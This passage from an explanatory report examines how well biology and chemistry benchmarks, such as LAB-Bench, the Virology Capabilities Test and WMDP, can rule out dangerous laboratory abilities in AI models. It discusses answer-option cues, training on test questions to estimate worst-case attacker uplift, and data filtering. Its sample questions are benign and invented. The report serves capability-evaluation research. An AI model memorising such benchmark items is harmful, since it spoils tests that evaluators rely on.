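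Every model Laurent and colleagues compared did worse on the new version in every category that both versions cover. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Besides dropping multiple choice, the new version involves longer documents and harder searches, and most of its questions are different, so the drop does not measure how much multiple choice had inflated the old scores.

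For some tasks, though, the benchmark separates these causes. Its questions about figures come in three versions. The model gets only the figure, the whole paper, or only the question, in which case it has to find the paper itself. Accuracy declines in that order. DNA tasks have similar versions, and models did very badly when they had to fetch the sequence from a source of their choice.

A rule-out should use the version that gives the model the most help. A user who already has the sequence can paste it in, so the job may not require the model to fetch it from a database. If the model also fails when given the sequence, that is stronger evidence for a rule-out. The new benchmark is harder and more realistic, which gives a model more ways to fail that a helpful user would remove. It is therefore more useful for tracking the progress of strong models than for showing what a model cannot do.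 CloningQA also has only 14 scenarios, so a model that would solve half of such scenarios in the long run would solve four or fewer about 9% of the time.

### Following and correcting a protocol

ProtocolQA is the troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench. Its makers took published protocols, changed something in each, and asked what would fix the resulting problem. For the glowing bacteria, an invented question of this type would be:

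> A protocol ends with the instruction to spread the bacteria on plain nutrient plates. The next morning a solid layer of bacteria covers each plate, and hardly any of them glow. What should the researcher change?
>
> (A) Use plates with twice as much nutrient
> (B) Use plates that contain the antibiotic
> (C) Keep the plates slightly warmer overnight
> (D) Use a plasmid without the resistance gene

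The answer is B. Without the antibiotic, the bacteria that never took up the plasmid grow as well, and they vastly outnumber the others.

Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the errors people make in real laboratories. They also point out that a real user can get the correct protocol, which has no planted error. A beginner with the published version, for example, would see the antibiotic plates on the list of materials. In terms of the five conditions, this second objection is that ProtocolQA tests something for which the user has an excellent substitute.

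The objection is right about the literal task, since nobody needs help with a protocol that someone has sabotaged. But a published protocol only rules out errors in the text. A beginner with the correct protocol can still pick up the wrong stack of plates, or use plates so old that the antibiotic has broken down. The same solid layer then appears, and nothing in the protocol explains it. A model that connects the layer with missing antibiotic can help. A model that can't make that connection when the mistake is in the text and the answer is one of four options is unlikely to make it when the text is correct. So failing ProtocolQA can be evidence that a model is poor at troubleshooting.

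This reply assumes that systems better at handling planted errors are also better at handling real ones, and some recent results bear on that assumption. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 2,000 protocols with planted errors and on 259 cases of errors that teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, had made in their own protocols. Experts found and corrected the teams' errors. The systems had to name the type of error and repair the protocol, with no options to choose from.

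The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone named the type of error correctly in 50.8% of the planted cases and 43.6% of the natural ones. When the group built a checking procedure around the same model, the figures rose to 66.9% and 54.4%. After the system learned from 400 further protocols with planted errors, each paired with a correct version, its accuracy rose to 77.6% on planted errors and 76.8% on natural ones. Learning from planted errors thus raised accuracy on natural errors by about 22 points, which suggests that the two kinds have a fair amount in common.

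All three systems use the same language model, so this does not show that planted errors would rank different models correctly. The natural errors were also errors in a text, and nobody carried out the protocols. The results support the claim that planted errors resemble the mistakes people make when they write protocols, but it remains open whether they resemble the mistakes people make when they do the lab work.

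*LabCompiler* also shows why a high score on this kind of question is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a low one. When the planted error was a missing step, Claude Opus 5 named the type of error in 78.4% of cases, but its repairs earned only 38.9 points out of 100. Recognizing that a step is missing is much easier than supplying it, and ProtocolQA asks only for recognition, so a model can do well on it and still be unable to fix a faulty protocol.

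Newer tests rely less on published protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions about each protocol. In each question, someone carries out a step badly and gets a poor result, and the model has to explain why in a short answer. Looking up the correct protocol doesn't help, because it isn't public and the mistake is in the execution. ProtocolQA2, the version in LABBench2, has 125 tasks with longer protocols, some of them unpublished, but most of the errors are still changes to the text, such as a different incubation temperature.

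Even someone with a correct protocol may need help adapting it to the materials and instruments they have. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such changes. Its 149 tasks, 27 of them on cell culture, are based on differences between published protocols and the versions that scientists made from them on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory records. Each task gives the model the published protocol and a question that a scientist might ask about changing or extending it. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task. Because the changes come from real experiments, the test also addresses the worry about artificial errors.

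All nine models had internet access. The best, Claude Opus 5, earned only 59.2% of the available points, and the other eight earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. This suggests that searching the web does not supply everything these tasks require, which gives some support to the no-substitute condition. The models did worse on tasks that called for tacit knowledge, such as knowing which approach an expert would consider best.

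But Sivakumar and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, and they warn that the scores may not reflect the routine adjustments that make up most daily work. They also allowed only one reply, whereas a real user could supply missing details afterward, such as which reagents are available. So a model that does poorly on these tasks might still be useful to a beginner, who mostly needs help with routine adjustments.

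### Working out what went wrong

In the worksheet, the beginner depended most on the model to read the plates and explain a failure. SecureBio designed its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) for that part of the work in virology laboratories. Its 322 questions, often with images, test the fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge that practical work requires. They cover methods such as growing cells and isolating viruses, with an emphasis on experiments that have gone wrong. The test leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

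A harmless question of the same type, for the glowing bacteria, could go with a photograph:

> The photograph shows a plate with the antibiotic ampicillin after two days in the incubator. Around each large, glowing colony there is a ring of tiny colonies that do not glow. Select every true statement.
>
> (1) The tiny colonies probably lack the plasmid.
> (2) The large colonies have broken down the antibiotic around them.
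> (3) Less time in the incubator would probably have meant fewer tiny colonies.
> (4) The researcher should continue with the tiny colonies, because they are younger.

Statements 1, 2 and 3 are true. Anyone who has worked with such plates for a few months recognizes the pattern and knows that biologists call the tiny colonies satellites. Searching for that word brings up the rest of the explanation in seconds. A beginner who doesn't know the word has to describe the plate to a search engine and may well pick the wrong colonies. A model or a colleague can help the beginner find the explanation, which is public but hard to find from the plate's appearance alone.

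The VCT's questions are meant to have answers that are not on the internet. This makes the test more likely than WMDP-Bio or ProtocolQA to meet the no-substitute condition, and Ho and Berg consider it substantially more informative than either WMDP or LAB-Bench. Necessity is harder to establish because the questions cover many specialized methods, and any particular job uses only some of them. A model could do badly overall but well on the few methods that matter, so an evaluator should score the relevant questions separately, although a score based on fewer questions is less certain.

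The VCT is also hard. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, so a low score alone does not distinguish an incapable model from a competent specialist. Part of the difficulty comes from the multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends. Ho and Berg note that models did worse in this format than when they had to write an answer without seeing any options, even though showing the options is usually assumed to make a question easier. A model could get one statement out of five wrong, score zero on the question, and still have given a user most of the right advice in a conversation. To rule out a capability, it would be safer to run the open-ended version too and require failure on both.

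SecureBio filled the gap in general methods with a second test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, modelled on the VCT. A panel of experts listed the methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the questions are requests for practical help with those methods. The methods include cutting DNA with enzymes, detecting proteins, and bacterial transformation (moving a plasmid into bacteria). Of all these tests, this one most closely matches the glowing bacteria example.

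It also does better than the VCT on necessity, because the same few methods recur in many jobs. It does worse on substitutes for the same reason. Makers of kits for common methods print troubleshooting guides, and thousands of people know the answers. Its questions are text only, so someone has already looked at the plate and described it. The VCT has the same limitation when evaluators use only its text questions, as they must for a model that can't accept images.

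Neither test can now rule out laboratory capability in the strongest models. In June 2025, the best score on the VCT was 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and 56.2% on the molecular biology test, higher than every expert who had taken them. The tests can still rule out capability in smaller models if the pass mark accounts for how poorly experts score.

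### Steps that no test covers

An evaluator who used these tests to fill in the worksheet for the glowing bacteria would still have empty rows. None of the tests measures whether the beginner can handle a pipette without causing contamination. An agentic test like *ABC-Bench* covers programming a laboratory robot, but most beginners don't have one. The tests also cover very little about obtaining equipment and materials. Ho and Berg found the same gap in the developers' tests for biological risk, which covered access to laboratories marginally at best, although sceptics consider getting access one of the main obstacles.

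Two other gaps in the tests are easier to overlook because they lie between the steps of laboratory work. One is noticing that something is wrong and choosing what to tell the model, which the question writer has always done in advance. The other is keeping a project going over days or weeks as each result changes the plan. Laurent and colleagues list such long iteration, along with unclear goals and physical work, among the things LABBench2 simplifies.

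These gaps do not weaken a rule-out that rests on some other necessary step, but a rule-in would need evidence about every row.

A written test score can't show whether novices could do the handwork or get the equipment for steps the test doesn't cover. Those steps may be real barriers, but an evaluator who calls a model harmless because of them needs separate evidence about people and laboratories. That evidence must be current, because the barriers can weaken without any change in the model. In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen the limits on equipment and materials, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around those limits.

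The table below shows what an evaluator can learn from each test, assuming the other three conditions (full effort, measured margin and currency) hold.

| Test | Step it touches | What failure would rule out | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Background knowledge, no particular step | Recall of published facts, but not help to a user who can look them up | Combining facts into a plan; all practical work |
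| Cloning Scenarios | Planning a DNA design | Useful advice on a new design, if the user has no software or specialist | Jobs with ready-made DNA; building the design |
| CloningQA (in LABBench2) | Planning a DNA design from start to finish | A complete plan without human help | Partial help to someone who can fill the gaps |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting a written protocol | Finding a fault that is on the page, and probably also faults that are not | Repairing the protocol; mistakes in handling |
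| ProtocolQA2 (in LABBench2) | Correcting a long protocol | Finding a fault without answer options | Mistakes in handling; back-and-forth with a user |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining a failed result | Diagnosing badly executed steps in unfamiliar protocols | Noticing and describing the failure |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Adapting a protocol | Difficult changes in a single reply | Routine changes; follow-up questions |
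| Virology Capabilities Test | Reading results and troubleshooting in virology | Specialist help, if the pass mark allows for low expert scores | General methods; easier problems; handwork |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting common methods | Help with common faults, if the user has no guide or colleague | Reading images; handwork; rarer methods |

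## Chemistry tests and what they leave out

Many chemistry students make an ester that smells of bananas. They heat isoamyl alcohol and acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) with a little strong acid as a catalyst, wash out the leftover acid with baking soda solution, and distil what remains to purify the ester. As with making bacteria glow, a beginner could attempt these steps with a model's help. Written questions can test some of the steps much better than others.

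### How chemistry differs at the bench

A chemist can't grow more material the way a biologist can grow more bacteria overnight. The starting materials limit how much product a synthesis can make, and every step loses some. If each of five steps keeps 80% of the material, 33% is left at the end. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who has worked on AI evaluations, raises the concern that evaluators who treat chemistry as part of biology will miss abilities such as planning a synthesis, scaling it up and working out why it failed.

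Reaction conditions suit written questions well, because the reasoning is in textbooks and often comes with numbers. Here is an invented example:

> A student heats one mole of the alcohol with one mole of acetic acid. Two thirds of the alcohol turns into ester, and longer heating makes no difference. What would turn more of the alcohol into ester?
>
> (A) More catalyst
> (B) A larger flask
> (C) More acetic acid
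> (D) More water

The answer is C. The reaction is reversible and reaches equilibrium when (ester × water) / (alcohol × acid) is about 4. If the acid and alcohol start in equal amounts, this happens when two thirds of each has reacted, since (2/3 × 2/3) / (1/3 × 1/3) = 4. With three moles of acid to one of alcohol, about 90% of the alcohol reacts. Adding more catalyst only makes the mixture reach the same equilibrium sooner.

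The effects of scale are harder to test. A reaction gives off heat throughout the liquid but loses it through the surface. A flask of the same shape but twice as wide holds eight times as much and has only four times the surface, so a reaction that stays cool in a small flask can overheat in a large one. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model knows this, but not whether the model can predict how a particular flask and stirrer will behave.

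A question can also test whether someone knows which starting materials a synthesis needs, but whether they can get them depends on suppliers, rules and money. Li and colleagues point out that reactions that need careful temperature control or must be kept away from oxygen are much harder outside a well-stocked laboratory. The same correct answer therefore helps a university student more than someone working in a kitchen.

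Purification and analysis often require judgement by eye. Chemists follow many reactions with thin-layer chromatography, in which the substances in a mixture move up a coated plate at different speeds and form separate spots. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* gives the example of a spot much higher than expected, which an experienced chemist interprets by remembering earlier plates. A question with a photograph can test part of this skill, but not whether the student prepared the plate properly.

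Finally, the chemist has to avoid getting hurt. Baking soda and acid give off carbon dioxide, so a student who shakes them together in a closed funnel has to keep letting the gas out. A student can get a correct explanation of this from a model and still forget to do it.

### WMDP-Chem

WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the WMDP benchmark, has 408 four-option questions. An early version had 412, which Li and colleagues sort into general knowledge (130), synthesis (78), deployment (65), sourcing (41), analysis (21), purification (20), avoiding detection (15) and miscellaneous topics (42). Purification and analysis, where a person at the bench would often need help, make up only 41 of the 412 questions, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score 90%.

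As with the biology questions, the group removed sensitive material, and two extra experts screened each question for it. On topics such as synthesis, where some questions are far more dangerous than others, the group wrote questions close to the boundary of what it considered sensitive. The group compared public and withheld questions only in biology, so the comparison does not show whether the public chemistry questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones.

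Li and colleagues also left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure whether removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to a model's general abilities.

The table combines their scores for two older models with those in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Muse Spark Contemplating is a version of Meta's Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents.

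| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Chem |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 59.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 81.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| Muse Spark | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 90.3% | 87.2% |

GPT-4 scored 22 points lower on chemistry than on biology, but for Muse Spark Contemplating the gap is only 3 points. Meta cites an expert baseline of about 60% on a subset of WMDP questions, and all six newer models score well above that on chemistry. Like WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Chem can help rule out capability only when a model scores close to guessing, so it can't rule out anything for these models.

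### General chemistry questions

ChemBench has more than 2,700 questions with reference answers, on topics that include analytical chemistry, organic chemistry and chemical reasoning. *Chemical weapons development*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site TakeoverBench, uses ChemBench to track progress towards that capability, which it defines as designing routes to chemical agents, giving usable instructions, and similar kinds of help. General chemistry questions are a distant proxy for any of these. The page gives a score of 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and notes that there has been no update for 13 months, so the score fails the currency condition for any model released since.

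Some models that can recall a lot of chemistry have failed at the basic task of working with a molecule's structure. Chemists often type a structure as a SMILES string, a line of letters and symbols such as CC(C)CCOC(C)=O for the banana ester. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) wrote 816 short-answer organic chemistry questions to test whether models can understand and reason about molecules. Models without special training in reasoning got 3% to 7% right. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, got 50% to 57% right at their highest settings, and could also turn SMILES strings into systematic chemical names.

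An evaluator who had tested only the first group might have concluded that language models could not do this kind of chemistry, which would have been true of those models but not of the reasoning models. Runcie and colleagues also gave the models no outside tools, although ordinary chemistry software can read SMILES strings. A model's failure without tools is therefore weak evidence about what a user with that software could achieve.

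### LabSafety Bench

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can recognize dangers in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 written scenarios, each developed from one of the multiple-choice questions. In one open-ended task the model lists the hazards in a scenario, and in the other it predicts the result of a particular unsafe action. Experts checked the questions and the reference answers, many of which GPT-4o had helped to draft.

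On the multiple-choice questions without images, GPT-4o scored highest, with 86.55%, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best open model, with 84.49%. No model reached 70% on the open-ended task of listing hazards. The format does not explain the drop, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85% at predicting consequences, which is also open-ended. The models struggled to notice every danger without a hint about where to look. In a scenario about heating flammable solvents, GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour.

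Doing well on multiple choice did not guarantee doing well on the scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 was near the top in both, but GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker version of GPT-4o, had the best score for listing hazards, 67.85%. It wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the experts' points. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o overtook it. The scoring therefore explains part of the disagreement between the two formats, but not all of it, because a similar reversal among the Mistral models remained when the lists were the same length.

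The models did worse on chemistry scenarios than on biology and physics ones. They were also better at naming common hazards (70% on average) than at spotting what someone might do wrong in the procedure (53%). A person following a model's advice would need help with mistakes in the procedure more than help with naming hazards. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2025, so the scores don't show what models can do in late 2026.

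### Would a failed quiz rule out helping a student?

Suppose a model takes two 40-question quizzes with four options per question, one on laboratory safety and one on planning syntheses, and gets 10 right on each, about what it would get by guessing. The model's user is a student who can already heat, separate and distil liquids safely but has never made the banana ester. Do these scores show that the model could not guide this student to a few grams of reasonably pure ester?

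The safety quiz fails the necessity condition. The student has to stay unharmed, but has already had safety training and does not need the model for that. Dangerous advice also does not reliably stop the reaction from working. A student who heats a flammable liquid over an open flame may well get the ester, and a user who cares little about injury would take more such risks. The quiz measures the chance of injury more than the chance that the reaction works.

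The student can also get the missing safety information from the label, a safety data sheet or a supervisor. The model can use such information too. When Zhou and colleagues gave the small model Vicuna 13B a short paragraph of general safety advice on the topic of each question, its accuracy rose by 22.78%. Failing the safety quiz is a good reason not to trust the model about safety, but the model could still guide the student successfully.

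The planning quiz is no better a measure of whether the model can help with this job, because many textbooks give the route to the banana ester. The student can choose the route without the model and then ask the model why the two layers will not separate or why the product boils over a wide range of temperatures. Answering those questions requires different knowledge from choosing a route.

If the student wanted a molecule that nobody had made before, the planning quiz would be more informative, because someone would have to plan a route without a textbook to copy. The no-substitute condition would hold if the student also had no planning software and no experienced chemist to ask.

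Even then, the evaluator would have to check that the quiz measured the model's full ability. A model might fail because the questions gave molecules only as SMILES strings, while a student would use names or drawings. Adding tools does not always help. In the LabSafety Bench experiments, a standard document-retrieval system lowered most models' accuracy. Extra training may help more. After training on part of the benchmark, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, almost matched DeepSeek-R1 at listing hazards. Some of that gain may have come from learning the style of the expected answers, but a user who can train a model could also improve it.

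The measured margin is very unlikely to be due to chance, because a model that would get 60% of such questions right in the long run would almost never score as low as 10 out of 40. The result is current only if the evaluator tested the version the student will use, with the same search and image tools.

So neither failure shows that the model couldn't guide the student to the banana ester. For the new molecule, failing the planning quiz could show that the model can't plan the route alone, if all five conditions held. The model might still give useful help with purification or troubleshooting once the student had a route from somewhere else. To rule out that help, an evaluator would need to ask about those steps, such as why a distilled product still contains alcohol, and include the spectrum or photograph that the student could show the model.

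### Chemistry in developers' reports

Developers publish less about chemical capabilities than about biological ones. The scorecard in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) compares Muse Spark with other developers' models on ten tests of chemical and biological capability. Only one, WMDP-Chem, is devoted to chemistry. It is also one of the six tests in the June report on Muse Spark Contemplating. The biological tests include troubleshooting in virology and molecular biology, while the only test specific to chemistry measures knowledge.

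The imbalance between biology and chemistry evaluations already existed in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that one developer's evaluations "prioritize biological capability evaluations". It also lists a set of four benchmarks in which WMDP-Chem was again the only chemistry benchmark.

Biology may deserve priority over chemistry. A reader of *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* objected that a pathogen could spread around the world, while chemicals seem unable to cause harm on that scale. The author agreed that chemicals do not reproduce, but replied that chemistry can still involve abilities that a biology test misses. This reply seems right, because whether chemistry deserves less effort is a separate question from whether biology scores can stand in for chemistry scores.

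Meta's own results suggest that biology scores can't be used to estimate a model's chemical ability. In its April report, Meta scored models on "bottlenecks" in chemical and biological threats. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical bottlenecks and 50.0 on the biological ones. Two open models that Meta does not name scored zero on the chemical bottlenecks but 25 and 29 on the biological ones.

Meta tests chemistry separately when it measures refusals. Muse Spark Contemplating refused 99.8% of the requests in an internal set about chemical weapons. But Meta's verdict on capability covers chemistry and biology together. Without safeguards, Meta could not rule out "high risk" for "Chemical and/or Biological" threats. A reader can't tell whether chemistry alone would have led to the same conclusion.

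Neither the papers on WMDP and LabSafety Bench nor Meta's June report compares chemistry scores with what people achieved in the laboratory. Without such a comparison, an evaluator has no measured sensitivity for a chemistry test, and a figure like 95% would be a guess. A low score can still justify a rule-out when a model fails very easy questions about a step that the user could not complete alone. If a model narrowly fails a harder test, the result is inconclusive.

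Giving the quiz to people who can already do the synthesis would give only a rough estimate of how often capable people fail it. If 20 students who had made the banana ester all passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate all 20 would pass about 5% of the time. If capable models also failed 14% of the time, a model that failed the quiz would still have about a 4% chance of being capable, using the 20% prior and the 90% failure rate for incapable models from the earlier Bayes example.

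## Guessing, answer cues and the choice of a pass mark

People and models that can do the work may still fail a quiz, and models that know very little may pass it. How often each happens depends partly on the format of the questions, so evaluators need to work out what a score means in a given format before they set a pass mark.

### Correcting for guessing

A model that scores 55% on a test with four options per question probably knows fewer than 55% of the answers. If it knows some of them and picks at random on the rest, it knows about 40%. On 100 questions, it would know 40, guess the other 60, and get 15 of those right. In general, if a model scores s on questions with m options each, the share of answers it knows is

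k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

The correction does not change how models rank on a single test, but it matters when evaluators compare scores from different tests. A model that scores 50% knows about 33% of the answers if each question has four options, and about 49% if each has 53.

The formula assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can only rule out two of the four options on each question, and guesses between the other two, scores 50% on average. The formula wrongly converts that score into an estimate that the model can identify a third of the answers. Narrowing four possible causes of a failed experiment down to two could still help a beginner, who might be able to test both.

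Blind guessing rarely works on multiple-response questions. With five independent statements, each as likely to be true as false, a guesser gets all five right with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. But this scoring gives no credit for partial knowledge, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The table shows the score of a model that judges each of five statements correctly with the same probability, independently of the others.

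| Statements judged correctly | Questions marked correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 74% | 22% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 88% | 53% |
| 95% | 77% |

Real statements about the same experiment are related, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, it shows how much this format magnifies differences, since judging 88% of statements correctly instead of 74% more than doubles the score.

### Clues in the answer options

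Choosing from a list requires recognition, while answering a beginner's question usually requires recall, because nobody has written the right answer down next to three wrong ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRYLAB-Bench*, a benchmark for biological design by AI agents, criticize tests with fixed answer keys for introducing "cueing effects", meaning that the options themselves help the model. They do not measure the effect, but it is easy to see in an invented example:

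> Why do biologists mix bacteria with glycerol before freezing them?
>
> (A) It feeds them
> (B) It dyes them
> (C) It kills mould
> (D) It limits the damage that ice crystals cause, so more of the cells survive thawing

The answer is D. Someone who has never heard of glycerol would probably still choose it because it is the longest and most carefully worded option. Even without seeing the question, a reader could tell from D that the subject is freezing.

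Many questions in WMDP-Bio have clues like this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the benchmark's questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Correcting the 46% for guessing would give an estimate that the test-taker knows 28% of the answers, even though the rule requires no biology.

The group then gave three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the same questions tended to be guessable for every model. Memorized answers probably don't explain the result, because the training data of Llama 3.3, which did best, reportedly ended in December 2023,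 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues needed a test without these clues because they were studying whether removing a subject from the training data keeps a model ignorant of it. They trained small models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about risky biology. They used a weak filter and a strong one, which removed more documents. The table gives each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio with both the questions and the options visible.

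| Training data | All questions | The 405 that gave themselves away | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models were trained on little text about these topics and still scored about 40% on the full test. Evaluators who expect a model without this knowledge to score 25% will therefore set their expectations too low. On the 868 remaining questions, the filtered models scored about 34%. In another version of the test, the group did not show the models the options. It calculated the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, adjusted for length, and took the most probable as the model's choice. The filtered models then scored at about chance.

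The 405 questions also measure some knowledge. The unfiltered model beat the strongly filtered one by 24 points on them, but by only about 9 points on the rest. If the models had relied on wording alone, their training data would not have made so much difference. One likely reason is that some of these questions have only one option that is a true statement, so a model with the relevant biology knowledge can pick it without seeing the question. Dropping such questions to remove clues also removes some of the test's ability to separate informed models from uninformed ones.

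A model might also do badly because it is not used to multiple choice. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 documents in multiple-choice format. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format explains very little of the gap between them.

### The same questions without options

OpenAI avoids answer clues in one of its tests by removing the options. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, describes a test of 108 ProtocolQA questions that OpenAI rewrote to require short written answers. OpenAI considers this version harder and more realistic than the multiple-choice original. But a model can now propose a sensible fix that the question writer did not list, and a grader has to decide whether to accept it.

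Scores on the original and rewritten questions are not comparable. If a model scores 60% on the original questions and 45% on the rewritten ones, the drop does not mean the model has become worse. The same is true when a newer model scores lower on the rewritten questions than an older model did on the original ones. To measure the effect of the format, evaluators have to give the same models the same questions in both formats.

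Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organization RAND did this for questions about choosing biology software in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). They wrote 61 questions and posed each one in two formats, with a list of 53 programs to choose from and without one. Thirty-two of the questions were about which program performs a certain function, such as generating protein structures, and the other 29 described a longer design scenario. Seven models with access to web search answered every question three times in each format.

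On the 32 questions about functions, six of the seven models scored above 80% when they had the list of answer choices, and all seven did slightly worse without it. Models also generally did better with the list on the scenarios, although refusals by some models make those results harder to interpret. The gap between formats was small, much smaller than one might expect from the answer cues in WMDP-Bio.

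Several features of the test explain the small gap. With 53 options, a blind guess succeeds only about 2% of the time, or slightly more when several programs are acceptable. The list contained only names, so no answer stood out as longer or more carefully worded. In the open-ended version, Lee and colleagues also accepted suitable programs that were not on the list. A model that did not remember a program's name could search for it. A four-option question about a failed experiment has none of these features, so the small gap does not show that removing the options matters little in general.

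Removing the options can even make a test easier, as it did on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where the version with options required selecting every true statement. Evaluators have to run both formats to find out which is easier.

### When clues and leaks matter

If the goal is to rule out a capability, clues do little harm and can even help. They raise the scores of capable and incapable models alike, so fewer models fail, but a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

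Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models can do the real task. If 40 of the capable models and 760 of the 800 incapable ones fail an open-ended test, a model that fails still has a 5% chance of being capable. If the test is multiple-choice and the options give clues, perhaps only 10 capable models and 560 incapable ones fail, so the chance that a failing model is capable drops below 2%. The drawback is that 200 incapable models that would fail the open-ended test pass the multiple-choice one, and the evaluator can conclude nothing about them.

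Answer cues raise a model's score only when they point to the right answer. If a question writer has made the wrong options longer to defeat the shortcut of picking the longest one, a model that tends to choose long answers will score lower than it would on knowledge alone. This makes the test harder in a way that has no counterpart in laboratory work.

Clues spoil comparisons because models differ in how well they use them. In the filtering experiment, for example, the strong filter lowered the score by 13 points on all of WMDP-Bio, by 9 points on the questions that did not give away their answers, and to about chance when the models saw no options. Each version therefore gives a different estimate of how much knowledge the filter removed. Clues also make it unfair to compare a model's multiple-choice score with the score of people who answered in writing.

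Leaked answers have much the same effects. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. If the model fails despite this exposure, the case for ruling out the capability is stronger. If it passes, the evaluator learns little, and its score can't be meaningfully compared with that of a model that has not seen the answers.

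Developers sometimes train models on test questions deliberately. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it. Their training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and the Cloning Scenarios from LAB-Bench, and they measured the result on other tests. If someone gave the trained model WMDP, a high score would mostly reflect its training on the answers. OpenAI did not release that model, but anyone who has the weights of an open model can train it on public questions.

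Developers can guard against leaks by keeping questions private. Besides TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not online, OpenAI uses an unpublished multiple-choice set on biological risk, made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and a proprietary test called Labwork Bench. On Labwork Bench, where models predict how changes to real protocols affect the results, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Leaked answers probably don't explain the gap, although outsiders cannot verify that the data stayed private.

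A developer's knowledge of the test can also lower a score, which is more dangerous when the score is used to rule out a capability. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter's keyword list from a collection of scientific papers supplied by the makers of WMDP, which includes papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. The filter may therefore have removed what the test asks about more thoroughly than it removed equally useful knowledge from other papers. This was acceptable in a study of whether filtering works at all. But a developer using such a score to rule out a capability would first need questions based on papers that were not used to build the filter.

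### Setting the pass mark

To rule out a capability, evaluators need a pass mark that nearly every capable model would reach. The best available way to find one is to test people known to be able to do the work and look at the lowest scores. Their average score is usually much too high a pass mark. If about half of competent people score below the average, using it as the pass mark gives the test a sensitivity of only about 50% among people.

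If 19 competent people take the test and the evaluator uses their lowest score as the pass mark, about 5% of other competent people can be expected to fail. The actual share could be higher if the 19 happen to be unusually good. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% would fail, the evaluator would need 59 people, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Few biology tests have had that many qualified people answer the same questions.

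The VCT shows the risk of choosing a pass mark without looking at human scores. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the virologists it recruited had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. For the human baseline, SecureBio gave them questions from areas they had named as their own. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access.

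A score at that level therefore does not show that a model is incapable. Almost none of these virologists would reach a mark of 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat 75% of them.

By that comparison, a pass mark of about 34% would fail roughly three quarters of the virologists. If capable models failed at the same rate, 150 of the 200 in the example would fail, along with all 800 incapable ones. A model that failed would still have a 16% chance of being capable, only slightly below the 20% chance before the test.

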